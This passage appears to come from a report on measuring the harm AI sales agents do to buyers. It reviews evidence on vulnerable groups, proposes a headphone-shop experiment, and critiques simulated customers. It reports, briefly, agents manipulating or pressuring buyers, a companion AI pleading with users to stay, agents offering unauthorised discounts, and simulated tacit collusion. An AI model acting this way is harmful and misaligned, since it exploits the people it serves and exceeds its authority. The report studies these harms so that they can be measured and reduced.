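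A deadline gives a buyer less time to compare offers and makes it harder to walk away. When language models bargained with each other, the side that lost more from delay got much less of the profit. People may respond the same way, but this evidence comes only from models. In Sabour and colleagues' study of purchases, the agent with psychological tactics used urgency in only 3% of its replies, so the study provides little evidence on whether urgency works on people.

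Being able to compare prices limits how much a buyer can overpay. If another shop sells the same coat for $100, an agent can't charge much more to someone who looks. A used bicycle or a bundle put together for one customer has no matching price to check. In imagined negotiations, people pushed back less against an algorithm than against a person, and in Anthropic's office market, people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice that they got worse prices. This evidence is indirect, and neither result shows how much more buyers pay when they can't compare prices.

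These conditions often occur together. Someone whose boiler fails in January needs a repair at once, can't judge the work and has no list price for it. If one buyer in five is inexperienced and one in four is in a hurry, and the two are unrelated, then one in twenty is both. An agent that harmed only those people would produce the pattern in the opening example, with an average gain and a heavy loss for 5% of buyers.

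### Who is missing from the experiments

Many of the people who seem most exposed to these losses hardly appear in the research. Sabour and colleagues accepted only people over 18 and excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness to protect them from distress. This sensible precaution removed people with a particular interest in one of the products, a weight-loss medication. De Freitas and colleagues also tested only adults, so their results can't show how children would respond to an AI companion that begs them to stay.

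Studies that include older people often have too few to analyse separately. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested whether training in how language models work changes people's response to persuasion, using tasks involving donations, payments and hotels. Only 12 of its 274 participants (4.4%) were 65 or older, and they were spread over six groups. De Freitas and colleagues used nationally representative samples in two of their experiments, which should include many more older people, and their data might show whether age matters.

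People in debt are even harder to identify in these studies. Sabour and colleagues recorded employment but not debt. Participants without full-time or part-time work changed their purchases somewhat more for the worse (p = 0.08), but there were only 14 of them. Akbulut and colleagues tested participants' financial literacy but compared results by agent, subject and country, not by literacy. Neither study shows how an agent would affect borrowers who are short of money, who face both high stakes and a deadline.

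The table sets out the best evidence for each situation.

| Situation | Kind of loss | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience with the product | Unsuitable or unneeded purchase | Larger sales gains among less experienced customers (Fang and colleagues) | Fairly good for sales, weak for harm |
| Quality that is hard to check | Poor product, possibly never discovered | More harmful choices in imagined purchases (Sabour and colleagues), but no clear effect on supplement purchases (Akbulut and colleagues) | Weak and mixed |
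| High stakes | Bad investment or costly commitment | More people switched funds and staked a $1 bonus (Akbulut and colleagues) | Good for influence on small or imaginary sums, weak for loss |
| Attachment to the agent | Lost time, possibly unwanted spending | People stayed 98 seconds instead of 16 after saying goodbye (De Freitas and colleagues) | Good for lost time, untested for attachment and spending |
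| Time pressure | Overpaying or buying in haste | Bargaining between language models | Inferred for people |
| No outside price | Overpaying | Imagined negotiations with algorithms | Weak |

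## Designing a study that could measure harm to buyers

Much of the evidence on who loses is weak because hardly any study has recorded both what buyers paid for a real product and what it turned out to be worth to them. Researchers could record both with existing methods. For example, they could open a small online shop that sells headphones and give each participant $60 to spend there or keep.

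### Sellers, money and products

A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of four groups:

- **No agent.** People use a search page with listed prices.
- **Neutral agent.** A language model has instructions to help each buyer find the best pair for them, or to say that none is worth buying. It sells at the listed prices.
- **Profit-seeking agent.** The same model, in the same chat window, has instructions to maximise the shop's profit. It can raise or lower any price by up to $10.
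- **Human seller.** A person on commission types in the same chat window and has the same freedom over prices.

Comparing the two agents shows how much the shop's commercial instructions harm buyers. Without the neutral agent, researchers could mistake the benefit of getting questions answered for proof that the sales pitch is harmless. The group served by human sellers shows whether buyers do worse with the sales agent than with the salesperson it might replace. Human sellers cost more, but a study could still afford them. Tannenbaum puts the cost of chat staff at $3.40 per conversation, compared with 6 cents for his company's agent.

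Participants need real money to spend, because nobody can lose anything in a hypothetical choice. Providing that money is expensive, and people may spend a gift more freely than their wages. Participants also have to receive the goods they buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a Princeton study, found after collecting its data that it couldn't deliver the e-books, so it paid people the retail price instead. This didn't affect their choices, because everyone had expected a book, but it would ruin a study that measures how buyers feel about a product after using it. Participants must also be free to buy nothing, or the study can't detect purchases they would have been better off without.

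The headphones should differ in price and profit margin, so that the most profitable pair is often not the best one for the buyer. If the best pairs always had the highest margins, researchers couldn't tell whether the agent was promoting a pair for its quality or its profit. They own the shop, so they can randomly vary which pair has the high margin. That makes the shop less realistic, because real margins usually depend on the product.

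### Finding out what the headphones are worth to a buyer

People have little reason to answer carefully when a researcher asks what they would pay for something. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method that rewards an honest answer:

1. A buyer states the most she would pay for a pair of headphones, say $42.
2. A computer draws a price at random between $0 and $60.
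3. If the price is $42 or less, she buys the headphones at that price. If it is higher, she doesn't get them.

If the computer draws $31, she pays $31 for headphones worth $42 to her and gains $11. A lower figure couldn't have reduced the price, because her figure decides only whether she buys. If she had said $25, she would have missed the $11 gain. If she had said $55, a draw of $50 would have made her pay $8 more than the headphones are worth to her.

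*A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020), which used this method to sell a university sweatshirt, cites earlier work that found no significant difference between the method's results and real purchase data. But the rules are unfamiliar, and *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites research in which the method failed with inexperienced participants. A study therefore needs practice rounds and a comprehension check. It also needs to carry out the sales. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants learned the rules and bid from a $15 allowance for access to an AI model, but the researchers didn't act on the bids, so anyone who suspected this had no reason to bid carefully.

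Even an honest bid shows only what a buyer thinks the product is worth at the time. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) proves that the method can fail to recover people's informed values when learning about a product takes effort. The same problem arises after a persuasive conversation. If the agent has convinced a buyer that the headphones will silence her train journey, she may honestly bid $55 for a pair she will value at $38 after using it. At a price of $45, her bid implies a $10 gain, but she will lose $7.

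The main valuation should therefore come later, say after three months of use. The researchers offer to buy the headphones back with the same method in reverse. The owner states the lowest price she would accept, the computer draws an offer, and she sells at that price if it is at least her minimum. By then she knows whether the headphones hurt her ears, and the effect of the sales talk has faded. The shop should sell pairs that are hard to find elsewhere, or owners may state the market price.

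After three months of use, a buyer still can't know some things about a product, such as that its battery will fail within a year. So before making the offer, the researchers give every owner the same page of independent test results. Someone who doesn't know which group each owner was in should write the page, because a slanted one would create a new bias.

Researchers could also make the buy-back offer to a random tenth of buyers on the day of purchase, to see how much valuations change with timing. The invented results below show why the timing matters. Surplus is averaged over everyone in the group, counting people who bought nothing as zero.

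| Group | Share who buy | Average price | Value on the day | Value after three months | Surplus per person on the day | Surplus per person after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 50% | $30 | $38 | $38 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Neutral agent | 60% | $30 | $40 | $40 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Profit-seeking agent | 70% | $36 | $46 | $42 | $7.00 | $4.20 |
| Human seller | 60% | $36 | $45 | $42 | $5.40 | $3.60 |

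On the day, the profit-seeking agent looks best for buyers. Three months later, it has left them $1.80 worse off than the neutral agent.

People also tend to ask more for something they own than they would have paid for it. This inflates the surplus of buyers but not of people who bought nothing, which biases the comparison toward whichever seller sells the most. If the three-month values in the table were 10% too high, the profit-seeking group's true surplus would be $1.26, which is 84 cents below the no-agent group's instead of 20 cents above it. Researchers should check whether such a correction would change their conclusions. Here it reverses the comparison with no agent but not the one with the neutral agent.

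Following people for three months costs money, and some will drop out. If disappointed buyers are the least likely to reply, the agent that disappointed the most people will look better than it is. Paying people well for the final survey reduces this risk, and comparing reply rates between groups helps reveal the bias. The researchers should also publish their choice of main outcome and their analysis plan before they see any data, so they can't pick the most striking of several results afterwards.

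### How many people the study needs

The number of people depends on how much surplus varies between buyers and how small a loss the researchers want to detect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 × variance ÷ effect²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If surplus has a standard deviation of $10, its variance is 100, and detecting a $1 loss takes 1,568 people per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers need to recruit 1,960 per group. With 1,568 people in each of the four groups, the $60 payments alone come to $376,320.

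The Princeton experiment had about 400 people per group, enough to detect a 10-percentage-point change in the share choosing a sponsored book. With 400 people per group, the headphone study could reliably detect only a loss of about $2 or more.

A study that finds no difference could still have missed a small loss to buyers. With 1,568 people per group, the 95% interval extends about 70 cents either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out an average loss of $1 but not one of 50 cents.

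Differences between kinds of buyer are much harder to measure. Suppose half of the participants are new to headphones, and newcomers lose 50 cents more than the others. Estimating the loss separately for each half doubles the variance, because each estimate uses half as many people, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. The 50-cent difference is also half the size of the $1 loss, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. In all, the study needs 16 times as many participants, or 25,088 per group. A smaller study could recruit only newcomers. With 1,568 per group, it could detect a $1 loss among them, but it couldn't show whether other buyers lose less.

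Researchers can also reduce the required sample size by asking all participants, before they shop, how much they would pay for a typical pair. If the answers correlate at 0.7 with later surplus, adjusting for them cuts the sample by about half. But the question may make people think harder about their budget than they normally would.

### Why simulated buyers can't replace people

Simulating customers with language models costs far less than running a study on 6,272 people with $60 each. Two recent benchmarks rate AI sales agents this way, and both show how much the results depend on the simulated customer.

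*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the SalesLLM benchmark, in which 15 models sold financial services and consumer goods to two simulated customers. One customer was GPT-4o, and the other was a model the researchers had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations. In English, the sales models' scores with the two customers had a correlation of 0.24, so scores with one customer explained only about 6% of the variation in scores with the other. The correlation was higher in Chinese, at 0.57, but one small model still ranked eighth with the GPT-4o customer and first with the other.

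As a customer, GPT-4o was easier to persuade and more tolerant of pressure than the specially trained customer. In one English conversation, after the customer asked for time, the sales agent tried a limited-time discount, claims of popularity and warnings of scarcity. The specially trained customer went from politely putting off the decision to refusing outright. The GPT-4o customer tended to stay polite, so a researcher who used only GPT-4o could conclude that pushiness doesn't hurt the seller.

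*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents selling Samsung phones to twelve scripted customers, each with a reason to resist, such as loyalty to Apple or a fear of wasting money. The share of conversations that ended in a purchase ranged from 24.2% to 72.6%, depending on the model that generated them. The researchers consider the highest rate unrealistic, but they had no human buyers to compare it with.

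Comparisons with real people suggest that simulated customers are too agreeable. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated and real customers in 2,790 sales conversations. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. The simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy, whom a study of harm particularly needs to simulate accurately. In customer service, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were more cooperative than 451 real people and rated the service more favourably (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

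Simulations may still be good enough to rank products roughly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate each of 530 people who had compared four AI models. The simulations reproduced the models' overall ranking but predicted each person's judgements far less well than that person's own repeated answers did.

Researchers couldn't measure buyer surplus with even a perfectly realistic simulated customer, because it gets no benefit from owning headphones. They have to invent what each pair is worth to it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a test with simulated shoppers, acknowledges that its invented values can't show a loss in people's welfare.

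Simulated buyers are still useful for finding faults in sales agents before those faults harm real buyers. Su and colleagues, for example, noticed that some agents offered discounts they had no authority to give.

### Instructed agents and deployed agents

The profit-seeking agent in the headphone shop would show what a model can do to buyers when told to maximise profit, but not how often companies give such instructions or what their agents do without them. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a mild commercial incentive had no effect, and the shopping agent harmed its simulated users only when explicitly told not to ask about a feature on which the rival product was better.

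Researchers therefore also need to audit the agents that companies have deployed, using the same interface as customers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports an audit of product recommendations from popular chatbots. Among answers that recommended a product, ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. Repeating a request could change which product was recommended. Many researchers use developer access (an API) because it is easier to automate, but its answers may differ from those customers see. For the same query, the websites shown with the API's answers and the customer interface's answers overlapped by an average of only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

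Researchers can combine an experiment with an audit to estimate the average loss to a shop's buyers. Suppose buyers in the headphone study lose an average of $3 each with the profit-seeking agent compared with the neutral one, and an audit shows that a shop's real agent acts like the profit-seeking one in one conversation in ten. If it is neutral in the other nine, the average loss is about 30 cents. A trial of the shop's agent would need more than 17,000 people per group to detect a loss that small.

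The calculation works only if the audit measures behaviour that harms buyers. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often Gemini used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so counting suspicious phrases in transcripts is not enough. The best test would add the shop's own agent, with its real instructions, as a fifth group.

### What even a good trial would miss

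Someone who buys headphones once has little chance to learn from a bad recommendation. Over twenty purchases, she might start to ignore the agent's praise, or she might trust it more and stop checking other shops. Researchers could keep people with the same seller for a year, but more of them would drop out than in a shorter study. Few people need several pairs of headphones, so a shop that sells groceries or clothes would suit such a study better.

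Buyers in one group can affect those in another. If the profit-seeking agent sells the last good products, people using the search page have to choose from what is left. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) measured a similar problem on Airbnb. When the company raised guest fees for only some homes, guests could switch to the others, which made the effect of the increase look larger than it was. This interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the estimated effect. Assigning competing homes to the same fee as a group reduces the bias, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the experiment needs more data.

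*Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) shows that interference can even make a test of higher prices indicate a negative effect when raising prices across the whole market would have a positive one. For instance, if a shop raises the prices of half its products, customers switch to the other half and the increase appears to lose money. If the shop raises every price, customers can't switch to products whose prices stayed the same, and the shop may earn more.

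A trial in a single shop can't show how buyers would fare if every shop used a sales agent. Buyers who dislike the agent in the trial can shop elsewhere, but they couldn't avoid agents that way if every shop had one. Buyers could also benefit if rival shops cut prices to win over people who use assistants to compare offers. In the theoretical model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, an assistant's effect on total buyer surplus can change from a gain to a loss and back again as buyers become less swayed by whichever feature stands out.

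Testing one company at a time can also miss what happens when several adapt together. In the simulated market of *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, consumer surplus rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned from experience and fell by 27.0% when only the platform did. Those changes add up to a fall of about 17%, but when both learned, consumer surplus fell by 37.1%. The simulation had no human buyers, so it can't predict the size of any real effect. Measuring a real effect would mean introducing agents in some cities or product categories and not in others, which would require many competing firms to cooperate.

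### Company data and participants' losses

A company that runs a sales agent has much of the information that researchers lack, including the agent's instructions, the profit on each product, the prices the agent offered and the conversations that ended without a sale. Access to this information is most useful if the researchers and the company agree on it before anyone knows the results, and if the company can't block publication. Otherwise the public may see only the trials that went well.

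Researchers can learn some of this from customers instead. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among people who hadn't visited the shop in the past week, visits to a recommended product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. About 89% of visits after a recommendation carried no sign that an assistant was involved, so the retailers' records would miss most of its influence. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Browsing records don't show what a product was worth to the buyer, but researchers could invite the same people to a buy-back three months later.

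A study of harm also has to let some people make bad purchases. The headphone study limits their losses, because participants spend money the researchers gave them and can't lose more than $60. After the final valuation, the researchers can refund anyone who made a bad purchase. They can't promise this in advance, because buyers who expected a refund would have nothing at stake.

Participants should also agree beforehand that they may be deceived, as the Princeton shoppers did, and learn afterwards what the agent was trying to do. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood.

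These safeguards would not justify steering people into bad loans or insurance. But if a company already uses a profit-seeking agent to sell such products, researchers could randomly give some of its customers a neutral one instead. Nobody would face a greater risk than before, and the trial would include older customers and people in debt, who are largely missing from the experiments so far. The company would have to bear any lost profit, so it might take part only if a regulator required it.
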